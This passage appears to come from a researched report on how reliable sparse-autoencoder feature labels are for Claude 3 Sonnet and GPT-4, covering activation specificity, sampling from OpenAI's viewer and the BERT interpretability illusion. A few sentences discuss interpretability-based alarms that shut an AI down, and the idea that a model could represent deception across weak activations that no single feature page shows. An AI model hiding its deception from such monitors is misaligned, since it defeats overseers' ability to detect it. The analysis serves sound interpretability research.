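4. Estimate by eye how many activations are stronger than that. Huben's answer is under 10%.

Burget had looked at the paper's charts 11 days earlier and reached a similar view. He would trust the latents only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and he noted that few activations are that strong. He also pointed out that a score of 1 is easy to get, so the number of activations scored 0 understates how many aren't really about the labelled concept.

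The estimate is rough. Reading a chart by eye could easily introduce a larger error than sampling, and so could Opus's grading. If the 1,000 activations were a random sample and 10% of all activations were strong, between 8% and 12% of the sample would usually be strong.

The second step also doesn't quite prove the conclusion. Even if activations near the median strength are typically irrelevant, most activations may not be, because Opus can give different scores to activations of the same strength. For example, if 60% of the weaker half and 20% of the stronger half scored 0, a typical activation near the median could score 0 although only 40% of all activations did. Huben's conclusion is safer if it covers scores of both 0 and 1, which include all texts that are at most vaguely related to the bridge.

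Even so, the result is quite damaging to the label, since Huben tested a latent that the team had selected for its straightforward interpretation. The paper has charts like this for only four latents, so outsiders can't repeat the check for the latents on deception or biological weapons, where a misleading label would matter more.

Low specificity is less damaging to the latent, because it is normal for detectors of rare things. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 100,000 relates to the bridge, and that 10% of the latent's activations do. Nine in ten activations would be unrelated to the bridge, but a token that activates the latent would still be 10,000 times more likely than a random token to relate to it. Whether low specificity is a problem depends on what people want to do with the latent.

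Huben similarly argues that the importance of weak activations depends on the use. They matter little to someone who steers a model by forcing a latent to ten times its maximum. But if someone wants to shut an AI down whenever its "code error" latent is active, most of the alarms could be false because of weak activations. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would then miss some real errors.

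### Why bucketed examples need counts

Huben needed the paper's chart because the browser page gives every activation bucket the same prominence, no matter how many activations the bucket holds. A hypothetical latent with three buckets shows how much this can matter.

| Bucket | Share of activations | Mean strength (maximum = 1) | Specificity | On topic, as a share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
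| Weak | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Medium | 15% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Strong | 5% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5% |

If $p_b$ is the share of activations in bucket $b$ and $s_b$ is the specificity there, the overall specificity is

$$S = \sum_b p_b s_b = 0.8(0.1) + 0.15(0.5) + 0.05(1.0) = 0.205$$

A reader who sees the same number of examples from each bucket and counts how many are on topic will get something close to the plain average instead:

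$$\frac{0.1 + 0.5 + 1.0}{3} \approx 0.53$$

So a latent that is off topic about four times in five appears to be on topic slightly more than half the time, even though the reader has judged every example correctly. Given only the three specificities, the true figure could be almost anything from 0.1 to 1.0. With shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, for example, it would be 0.67.

One of Huben's co-authors, commenting on the post, proposed a third figure: the total strength of the on-topic activations divided by the total strength of all of them. If $m_b$ is the mean strength in a bucket, and on-topic and off-topic activations within a bucket are about equally strong, this comes to

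$$S_m = \frac{\sum_b p_b m_b s_b}{\sum_b p_b m_b} = \frac{0.008 + 0.03 + 0.045}{0.08 + 0.06 + 0.045} \approx 0.45$$

The 0.205 and the 0.45 are both correct, but they measure different things. The 0.205 is the chance that a randomly chosen activation is on topic, which is what someone building an alarm needs. The 0.45 is the share of the latent's total output that goes to the topic, which may be closer to what the rest of the model receives. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which looks for signs of deliberately trained quirks inside models, reports both kinds of figure, though across latents and not within one. It gives the fraction of active latents relevant to a quirk and their share of the total activation. The 0.53 isn't useful because it depends on where the publisher happened to draw the buckets.

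Huben asked for bucket shares, so the browser pages probably did not give them in June 2024, and the paper doesn't mention them when it describes how the team collected the examples. Adding the shares would reveal nothing more about Claude's size or weights, so there is no obvious safety reason to omit them.

Even with counts, the estimate would be imprecise. If a page showed ten random examples from each bucket of the invented latent, the standard error on the 0.205 would be about 0.08, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.36. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the weak bucket, where ten examples represent 80% of the activations. A page designed for checking labels would therefore show many more weak examples than strong ones, although strong examples make a page more interesting to browse.

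Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024) refers to 3,000 random features that Anthropic published. If that is right, outsiders can see more than the latents the team picked, and they have a good sample for estimating how many latents look readable. To estimate how specific a typical latent is, they would still need the missing counts of its activations in each bucket.

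### Do weak activations matter?

The paper had already addressed Huben's objection. Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful, so low scores there don't worry them much. They have seen that rounding activations below some threshold to zero can improve specificity at the weak end "without substantially increasing the reconstruction error" (the gap between Claude's real activity and the autoencoder's approximation). They also say the largest activations affect Claude's behaviour most.

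The evidence about reconstruction error lacks a number and a threshold, and it is also weaker than it sounds because the error depends on squares. If the latent's direction has length 1 and is unrelated to the rest of the error, removing an activation of strength $f$ adds about $f^2$ to the error. Removing an activation of 0.1 therefore adds about 0.01, while removing one of 0.9 adds about 0.81. In the invented example, if every activation is assigned its bucket's mean strength, the weak bucket accounts for 80% of the activations and 43% of the total strength but only 11% of the squared strength. Rounding all the activations in that bucket to zero would barely raise the error, whether or not the model used them.

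*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In some models, one direction accounts for so much of the activity that an autoencoder can score well overall by reproducing it, even with large errors in everything else. Whether Claude 3 Sonnet is such a model isn't public. If it is, a small rise in total error could mean a large rise in error in the part of the activity that carries the content.

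The point about behaviour is more convincing for a single activation. Removing a strong activation changes Claude's activity more than removing a weak one of the same latent, because there is more to remove. The correlation of only 0.12 between activation and the effect of removal doesn't contradict this, because it compares different latents on the same prompts. But weak activations are far more numerous, so their combined effect could still be considerable. Huben's co-author says that removing smaller activations harms a model's predictions less than removing larger ones, but still does some harm.

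More worryingly, the co-author also says a model might represent something like deception in the weak activations of several latents at once, so that no single page would show it. The co-author acknowledges that Anthropic's experiment with the code-error latent is some evidence against this, since forcing down that one latent was enough to make Claude ignore a bug. However, the experiment covered only one latent on a few prompts.

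Anthropic could test its position by setting every activation below, say, a tenth of its latent's maximum to zero, in all the latents at once, and running Claude on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues already use a suitable measure, downstream loss, which is how well the model predicts text when the autoencoder's approximation replaces its real activity. A fair comparison would also remove strong activations with the same total strength. Anthropic would be largely right if removing the weak activations hardly changed the loss and removing the strong ones changed it a lot. If both raised the loss by a similar amount, the weak activations would be carrying information that the labels don't describe. Joseph Bloom, replying to Burget, also thought that a thorough study of removing weak activations could help.

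An average over ordinary text could still hide effects on a few subjects. A useful additional test would be to set the Golden Gate latent to zero on passages about Alcatraz that activate it weakly, and see whether Claude becomes less likely to mention the bridge or San Francisco. This would help show whether the weak activations on nearby landmarks are a real generalisation or just noise. The test would need to examine which words become less likely as well as the size of the effect, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that the latents with the largest effects often reproduce the dominant direction.

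The two sides may agree more than they appear to. Replying to the co-author, Huben suggests treating each latent as off until it reaches about half its maximum, so that readers see only what the model is "strongly thinking about". That would also fit Anthropic's view, but it would discard weaker activations that are on topic. If the invented latent counted as active only in its strong bucket, its specificity would be perfect, but it would lose about three-quarters of its on-topic activations (15.5 of the 20.5 percentage points). Huben therefore asks how many tokens have any latent active above a given fraction of its maximum. If very few do, the labels describe Claude's activity well only on a small part of the text it processes.

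### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week as the paper, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet on its public website for 24 hours. Users clicked a small picture of the bridge and could then ask the model anything. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge. The paper reports similar behavior when the team forced the latent to ten times its maximum, but the announcement doesn't give the value used for the public version.

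Unlike the browser, the demonstration let people test causation on prompts that Anthropic hadn't chosen. In his blog post *Golden Gate Claude*, Simon Willison describes asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it would suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Anthropic is very unlikely to have prepared for that question. A sceptic could ask ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet the same question to see whether the bridge disappeared, and could repeat the test often enough to estimate a success rate. The paper doesn't report a success rate for any latent.

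These conversations are good evidence that steering Claude strongly along the latent's direction makes it write about this particular bridge rather than bridges or San Francisco in general. Huben accepts that the demonstration and the paper together establish what the latent means at very high activations. But the demonstration couldn't settle the dispute about weak activations, because Anthropic had set the latent to a single strong value and users never saw its activation on their own text. Users also had to rely on Anthropic's account of how the demonstration worked. The company stresses that it hadn't told Claude to play a part or trained it on extra text, but a hidden instruction to talk about the bridge could have produced many of the same replies.

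*Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* quotes a user who complained that the steering "breaks the model too much", causing it to misread questions, and who wished that Anthropic had provided a slider for the strength. With a slider, users could have turned the latent down to a twentieth of its maximum, well within the range that Claude produces by itself, and checked the answers for any sign of the bridge. Thousands of people trying this on their own questions would have produced direct evidence on whether weak activations affect what Claude writes.

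## The GPT-4 viewer

OpenAI opened its viewer on June 6, 2024, 16 days after Anthropic's browser. The viewer had an "I'm feeling lucky" button, which the Claude pages seem to have lacked, that opened the page of a random latent. By pressing it enough times, a visitor could estimate how many latents make sense without relying on examples OpenAI had picked. But the button could reach only a small part of the autoencoder, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how OpenAI chose that part.

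The autoencoder has 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activity, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a layer late enough to hold many concepts but not so late that it specialises in predicting the next token. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on activity from halfway through Claude. Only 7% of the GPT-4 autoencoder's latents are dead, which leaves about 15 million live ones. Claude's largest autoencoder is twice the size but has about 12 million live latents.

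GPT-4 processed the autoencoder's training text in pieces of only 64 tokens, or a few sentences. Gao and colleagues admit that this may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. To learn a latent for breaking a promise, for example, the autoencoder would need texts in which a promise is made and broken within about 50 words. The team also ran short of compute and stopped training the autoencoder before it converged.

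OpenAI released weights only for its autoencoders on GPT-2 small, which anyone can now browse through Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024).

### Keeping the k strongest latents

OpenAI's rule of keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring latents is called TopK:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}^{\text{pre}})\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{pre}}$ is a constant list that the autoencoder subtracts first and adds back at the end. Each of Anthropic's latents has a fixed threshold, but under TopK the threshold changes from token to token, because a latent is active only if its value is among the k largest for that token.

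The made-up French sentence from earlier shows how this affects a page, if we ignore the constants and set $k = 1$. At "pont", where the activity is $(3, 1)$, the bridge latent scores 3 and the French latent scores 1, so only the bridge latent is active. At "le", where the activity might be $(0.1, 0.6)$, the French latent has the higher score, 0.6, so only the French latent is active. The French latent's page would then shade "le" and leave "pont" white, although the latent scored higher on "pont". An unshaded word therefore means that at least $k$ other latents scored higher there, and the page's own latent may still have responded to it. This makes the pages even less useful for judging sensitivity.

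TopK should help with specificity, though. Gao and colleagues say it effectively sets small activations to zero, which makes randomly chosen activations of a latent more likely to share one meaning. They tested this by deriving simple text patterns from some of each latent's activations and checking how many of its other activations the patterns matched. With TopK, the patterns matched more than 1.5 times as many as with an ordinary autoencoder, and were only slightly worse at avoiding text on which the latent was inactive.

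In the argument about the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Huben suggested ignoring weak activations. OpenAI's autoencoder already discards many of them, yet Gao and colleagues still list as a limitation that a large fraction of random activations, "especially in GPT-4", don't have a single clear meaning. Discarding weak activations seems to reduce the problem without solving it.

The team kept most latents alive with two measures. They started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its direction, and they added a second training goal for dead latents. If $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the error that the active latents leave behind, and $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is an attempt to reproduce that error using only dead latents, training minimises

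$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Without any such measures, up to 90% of latents died in the team's tests. A low share of dead latents means that the autoencoder wastes less of its capacity, but it isn't evidence that the rescued latents are readable. They learn from whatever the others couldn't explain, so they could easily be harder to read than average.

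### The 65,536 available latents

Willison's blog post from the day of the release, *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, quotes a note on the viewer: "Only 65536 features available." That is about 0.4% of the 16 million features described in OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), or one in 256 if "16 million" means $2^{24}$. The announcement links to "many other interesting features", so readers could easily conclude that all 16 million have pages.

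The 65,536 latents are still far more than the roughly 145 that Anthropic identified in its paper, and too many to have been picked by hand. The number is $2^{16}$, which suggests that OpenAI cut the list off at a power of two. It is also the number of latents in exactly two of the 512 equal parts into which the team split the autoencoder for training, again assuming $2^{24}$ latents in total.

If OpenAI took the latents numbered 0 to 65,535, they should be roughly equivalent to a random sample. Gao and colleagues started every latent in a random direction, and they describe nothing about the training that favours low numbers. Latent 5140, which Willison mentions, and the six latents printed in the conference version of the paper are all in this range. But OpenAI may have chosen the latents another way, for example by keeping only those that were active on enough public text, and then renumbered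 them. That example would favour common subjects.

A visitor could have partly checked this by counting empty pages. About 7% of the 65,536 latents, or roughly 4,600, were dead, so about 7% of the pages in an unfiltered sample would be empty. A few more would be empty because their latents were inactive on the texts the viewer used. If 100 presses of the button had produced no empty pages, either OpenAI had removed the dead latents or the button skipped them, because the chance of missing them all by luck is $0.93^{100}$, or less than 0.1%. A sample without dead latents would still support claims about living latents, but not about all 65,536.

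The viewer's texts came from a version of The Pile without its copyrighted parts, because OpenAI didn't show its own training text. According to Willison, this version leaves out two collections of books, two of subtitles and one of web pages. The snippets in the paper read mostly like patents, court opinions, biomedical papers and computer code. Much of the text on the Claude pages was fiction and dialogue, so the same kind of latent could look quite different in the two browsers. For example, a latent for flattery might show a toast to an emperor on the Claude pages and a polite letter to a judge in the GPT-4 viewer. As with Claude, a latent that responds mainly to chatbot conversations could appear empty or misleading.

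OpenAI briefly describes a page as showing documents on which the latent is active. The conference version of the paper prints random activations as well as top activating examples. Gao and colleagues also refer readers to the viewer for the effects of ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and seeing which next words become more or less likely. Their worked examples of ablation all come from GPT-2 small, as does their one example of steering, on a latent for profanity. So they make no causal claim about any particular GPT-4 latent that a visitor could try to check.

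### Highlights and latent 5140

The homepage displayed a selection of latents that OpenAI found interesting. OpenAI's announcement includes an example from GPT-4, labelled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed", with five snippets. One is about days that fall short of perfection, another is about software with warts, a third is a warning against putting hope in the wrong places, and a fourth describes churches as part of an imperfect Earth. But the fifth expresses amazement at the perfection of a three-dimensional image without "the slightest blurring". "Perfection and the lack of it" would fit all five better, so a careful reader can improve on the label even for a latent that OpenAI chose to showcase.

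The button let visitors see latents beyond the highlighted ones. It could draw only from the 65,536 latents that had pages, out of 16 million, and OpenAI doesn't say whether each of those was equally likely to appear.

Willison found latent 5140 the most interesting of those he looked at. It seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. He doesn't say whether he reached it with the button, but a latent with no obvious subject would have been an odd choice for the homepage, and a gallery of clear examples would have left it out.

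This latent can be interpreted in at least two ways. It may respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron in the tiny 2023 model that responded to both Korean text and academic citations. Or it may respond to something the three subjects share, such as people putting a matter before an authority. A reader who looks for a common theme in a handful of snippets can nearly always find one, so finding one here is only weak support for the second interpretation.

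A visitor can test such a theme without access to GPT-4 by reading half of the page's snippets, writing down a rule, and checking it against the second half. Ideally, another person would first mix the second half with snippets from other latents' pages, so that a rule as vague as "someone communicates something" would fail because it fits every snippet. Even with the mixed snippets, this procedure tests only the rule's specificity.

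Latent 5140 shows that not every GPT-4 latent has an obvious meaning. It doesn't show how common such latents are, because Willison doesn't say how many he opened and he mentioned this one for its strangeness. To estimate how common they are, he would have had to record every page the button opened, including the dull ones.

### What 100 presses can establish

Suppose that a visitor presses the button 100 times and judges 70 of the latents clear. If the draws are random, a standard 95% interval for the true share is

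$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.7$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%. As with the earlier sample of 100, the size of the autoencoder hardly affects the interval.

Selection, on the other hand, matters enormously. If a company publishes a share $q$ of its latents and a share $c$ of those are clear, then all we know about the overall share $S$ is that

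$$qc \le S \le qc + (1 - q)$$

With 1% of latents published and every published latent clear, $S$ could be anything from 1% to 100%. Checking more of the published latents doesn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the unpublished 99%.

Which calculation applies to the GPT-4 viewer depends on how OpenAI chose the 65,536 latents. If the choice was effectively random, the visitor's range of 60% to 78% applies to the whole autoencoder. If OpenAI chose them in some unknown way, the range applies only to the available latents, and the share for the whole autoencoder could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 99.9%. The first case is much more likely, for the reasons above. OpenAI could settle the question by saying how it chose the latents.

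Random draws are poor at finding rare things. The chance that a kind of latent making up one in a thousand appears at least once in 100 draws is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

A visitor relying on the button would need about 3,000 presses for a 95% chance of seeing one. Similarly, if none of 100 random latents is about, say, biological weapons, the visitor can conclude only that such latents probably make up less than 3% of the total, which could still be nearly half a million latents.

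Even opening every page might not turn up a latent of an even rarer kind. If one latent in a million is of a certain kind, the full autoencoder has about 16 of them, and the chance that any is among 65,536 random ones is only about 6%. For the latents most relevant to safety, a curated list like Anthropic's is therefore more useful than a random button because it can show that a rare latent exists, though the button can still show what an ordinary latent is like.

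Checking OpenAI's admission about random activations takes two stages of sampling: latents first, then activations of each. If a visitor draws $n$ latents and reads $m$ random activations of each, the variance of the estimated share of clear activations is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much latents differ from each other in specificity and $\sigma_w^2$ measures the variation within latents. Suppose the average specificity is 50% and the standard deviation between latents is 30 percentage points, so that $\sigma_b^2 = 0.09$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.16$. Then:

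| Latents | Activations read for each | Total read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 3.1 points |

One activation from each of 500 latents gives a better estimate than 50 from each of 100, with a tenth of the reading. Pressing the button repeatedly is therefore the better way to learn about GPT-4's latents in general, while the long page of examples is for people interested in one latent.

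This average counts every latent equally, but some latents are active far more often than others, so the share of all activations that are clear could be quite different. For instance, Gao and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 small that is active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations are on highly repetitive text, but randomly sampled ones look unrelated.

### Six latents with random activations

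The June 2024 version of the paper by Gao and colleagues has no examples from random latents. The version for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, shows three cherry-picked latents and three random ones, with five top sequences and five random sequences for each. The captions don't name the model, but the latents' numbers are all in the viewer's range, and one latent responds to the idea of ratification in English, Danish and French. The team say they tended to find latents that recognise a concept in several languages in GPT-4.

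OpenAI labelled only the cherry-picked latents. For the random three, the table uses a plain description that fits all of their top sequences.

| Latent | How chosen | Label or description | Top sequences that fit | Random sequences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28719 | Picked | Adenosine/dopamine receptors | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5, or 5 on a loose reading |
| 50233 | Picked | Comparisons | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
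| 17441 | Picked | Ratifications (multilingual) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 63607 | Random | The word "academy" | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 6548 | Random | Comments in computer code | 5 of 5 | 3 or 4 of 5 |
| 47982 | Random | "By", introducing a means | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

All 30 top sequences fit the descriptions, but only 20 to 25 of the 30 random ones do. For the last three latents, the descriptions were written from the top sequences, so those were bound to fit, and the random sequences are a fairer test.

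The "academy" latent is the easiest to follow. Its top sequences include the American Academy of Poets and a Polish academy. Three of its five random sequences also name academies, including the Ukrainian academy of sciences. The other two mention the journal *Archive for Rational Mechanics and Analysis* and the Hall of Flame museum. The latent may respond more weakly to names of learned or cultural institutions in general, or those two may be noise, but the top sequences alone wouldn't raise this question.

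The receptor latent shows how much a score can depend on the grader. Of the five random sequences, only one names a dopamine receptor, three are about dopamine itself, and one is about a receptor for a different chemical. A strict grader would score this latent one out of five, and a lenient one would score it five out of five for "signalling between nerve cells". None of the ten sequences mentions adenosine, so a reader can't confirm that part of OpenAI's label.

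On a strict reading, the cherry-picked latents do little or no better than the random ones. 10 or 11 of their sequences fit, compared with 10 of 15 for the random latents. On a loose reading, 14 of the cherry-picked latents' sequences fit. Fifteen sequences from three latents are far too few to tell which reading is closer to the truth. All three random latents have a recognisable pattern, which is encouraging, but with a sample of three, the true share could be as low as 29%.

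The random latents are also much duller than the highlighted ones. A unit for the word "by" in phrases such as "connected by the conduit" is entirely plausible in a language model, but nobody would choose it as a highlight. Gao and colleagues write that "typical features are not of particular interest". In a forum discussion of the paper, one of the team expects a full map of a model to be a huge network in which each unit does "some really boring tiny thing". Visitors who judged GPT-4 by the highlights would get a misleading idea of what its latents are usually about, even if every label were correct.

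### OpenAI's stated limits

OpenAI presents the viewer as a way "to get a sense of" what the latents may correspond to, not as proof. The viewer serves this modest purpose well. OpenAI lists the main weaknesses of the work in its announcement.

The first admission is that many latents are hard to interpret, either because they follow no clear pattern or because some activations are unrelated to the latent's usual subject. It is the only admission a visitor could confirm directly, by pressing the button and reading random activations. The visitor could also estimate the proportion of such latents, which is given only as "many" in the announcement and "a large fraction" in the paper.

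OpenAI also says that it has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid. Gao and colleagues say this is partly because an explanation can be much too broad, like "the word stop" in the earlier example. Testing for this requires finding text that fits the explanation and seeing whether the latent stays inactive on it. The test needs so much text that using GPT-4 to predict activations from an English explanation takes an extremely large amount of computation.

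The team therefore used a method that needs less compute but works only for simple patterns. For each text that activates a latent, the method finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces tokens with blanks to see which ones matter. The result is a pattern that a program can check on other text, such as "don't", followed by any word, followed by "stop". When the team ran GPT-2 small on activations predicted from such patterns, the best result beat a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. That is a low standard, and the patterns left most of what the autoencoder captures unexplained.

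Better tests have been slow to arrive, so a visitor who doubts a label in the GPT-4 viewer can't settle the matter by looking up a score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the benchmark mentioned earlier, partly by rerunning its measures on the same autoencoder with different random seeds and trying them on artificial cases with known answers. Two of the measures did badly enough that Chanin recommends against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

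Gao and colleagues ran one test of whether the GPT-4 autoencoder contains particular concepts. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a text is about sport, whether it is in German, or whether a phrase is "living room". For each task, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. The predictions improved during training, although the autoencoder wasn't trained on the tasks, and the latents predicted the answers better than the raw numbers in GPT-4's activity did. This is good evidence that the autoencoder picks out some concepts that people recognise. The team acknowledge that their choice of tasks assumes GPT-4 would naturally use these concepts. Even if OpenAI published the index numbers of the best latents, visitors probably couldn't look any of them up, because only one latent in 256 has a page.

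Visitors are least able to check the team's admission about how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder misses. When the team replaced GPT-4's activity at that layer with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% as much compute. Confirming this would require GPT-4, the autoencoder and OpenAI's private records of how performance rises with compute. Gao and colleagues gave an oral presentation at ICLR in April 2025, but that doesn't let outsiders rerun the GPT-4 experiments.

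The same result can sound much better. Earlier papers used a measure that compares the autoencoder with deleting the activity altogether:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{auto}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L$ is the model's error in predicting text when the activity is set to zero, replaced by the approximation, or left alone. On this measure, Gao and colleagues' autoencoder scores 98.2%. But setting the activity to zero damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any approximation looks good by comparison. If GPT-4's normal error were 2 and its error with zeros were 12, a fidelity of 98.2% would mean an error of 2.18, and an increase of 0.18 can make a language model much worse. To their credit, the team put the 10% in the text and the 98.2% in a footnote.

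More latents might not close the gap. OpenAI suggests that a full map of a frontier model may need billions or trillions of them. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that a GPT-4 autoencoder with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active at a time, fails to explain:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term doesn't depend on $n$. For $k = 128$, one of the values they tried, the formula gives about 23% unexplained with 16 million latents and 18% with a trillion. A trillion is far outside the range they tested, so the second figure is only a rough guide. The team suspect that some of the remainder is activity with little or no structure, in which case it may contain no more readable latents. It could also be structure that this kind of autoencoder can't represent efficiently. Visitors can't use the viewer to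 distinguish these possibilities, because its pages show only what the autoencoder captured.

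## Experiments on what top activating examples hide

Outsiders can't run new text through Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 and see how the latents activate, but researchers can do this with public models. They can also change the collection that a page's examples come from, or replace the trained model with a random one. These pages often still look readable, even when the obvious label is wrong.

### One neuron, several meanings

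In a well-known study published three years before either browser, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences through it and recorded its final-layer activity at a marker that BERT adds to every sentence, which gave them 768 numbers per sentence, one for each neuron. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For each neuron they chose, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection.

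Neuron 221 seems to mean something different in each list. On Quora, its top sentences are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they start with a date and describe an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they describe people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who saw only one of these lists could easily label the neuron and would have no reason to doubt the label.

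To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at each of 87 sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They didn't know whether a set held top sentences or random ones.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random mixture of neurons | 33 | 82% | 18% |
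| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The second row is more worrying for feature browsers because the top sentences for a random mixture of neurons were as readable as those for a single neuron, even though nobody has any reason to think BERT uses that direction. So a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that a direction matters to the model.

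Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT keeps the parts separate. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its 768 numbers with high accuracy. A made-up example with two numbers per sentence shows why this matters. A sentence with activity $\mathbf{x}$ scores $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ along a direction $\mathbf{v}$. Let $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$, and suppose the Quora questions furthest along this direction are about songs, near $(2, 5)$, while the furthest Wikipedia passages are about dated events, near $(2, -5)$. Both groups score about 2 and top their own lists, although they have nothing else in common.

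The second explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The top ten sentences in any direction are often neighbours, so they share a subject even if the direction doesn't represent it. By the team's measure, the top sentences resembled a sentence's nearest neighbours more than twice as strongly in directions that annotators found meaningful as in the rest. Unusual sentences add to the problem. One question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top places. But the illusion persisted when the team removed the most unusual 10%.

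The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

Some of BERT's directions do have a stable meaning. The team also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose, across five equal groups of sentences. Chance alone would produce this pattern for about 1.7% of word-neuron pairs. It appeared for 27% of pairs in the novels, and for 1.9% in all four collections at once, where chance would produce almost none. So only about 7% of the relationships that held in the novels held in all four collections.

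The team recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets. Visitors to a feature browser can roughly do this by sorting a page's snippets by type, such as dialogue, news or code, and checking whether the label fits each type.

### The "don't stop" neuron

A label can also fit every example on a page and still be much too broad. The standard example comes from OpenAI's study of GPT-2 neurons, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation alone. Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, was the first on the team to notice that explanations tended to be too broad. He found a neuron that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop"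 still scored highly.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is "stop", and that one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't". We score the explanation "the word 'stop'" on five of the neuron's top texts and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. The top texts all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", so the explanation gets them right. It could go wrong only on a random text that contains "stop", and the chance that any of the five does is

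$$1 - 0.9999^{320} \approx 3\%$$

The explanation will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, but on ordinary text, nine in ten of its predicted activations would be false. If the neuron and the prediction are both either on or off, their correlation on that text would be about $\sqrt{1/10}$, or 0.32.

A person reading the top texts might do better than GPT-4 and notice that "don't" or "can't" always comes first. But the same reader could easily choose a label that is too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out in a July 2024 blog post that "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow for a unit that also responds to "won't stop". To choose between the three labels, the reader would need to see how the unit responds to "stop" alone, "never stop" and "won't stop". A page of activating texts includes such phrases only if they activate the unit or appear near something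 else that does.

Researchers with access to the model can test such phrases directly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the company's summary of the neuron study, describes having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, which raised the scores. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT-2 explanations more strictly and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates.

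Gao and colleagues expect broad explanations to become a worse problem as autoencoders grow, because the latents become rarer and more specific. In the invented case, a latent for one "stop" in a thousand would leave the score almost unchanged, while the correlation on ordinary text would fall to about 0.03. Random text is a poor test of such latents because it rarely contains a near miss. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) suggests using texts that activate a latent with a similar direction instead. It reports that earlier work of this kind found many explanations that did not distinguish between latents with similar directions.

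### Random transformers

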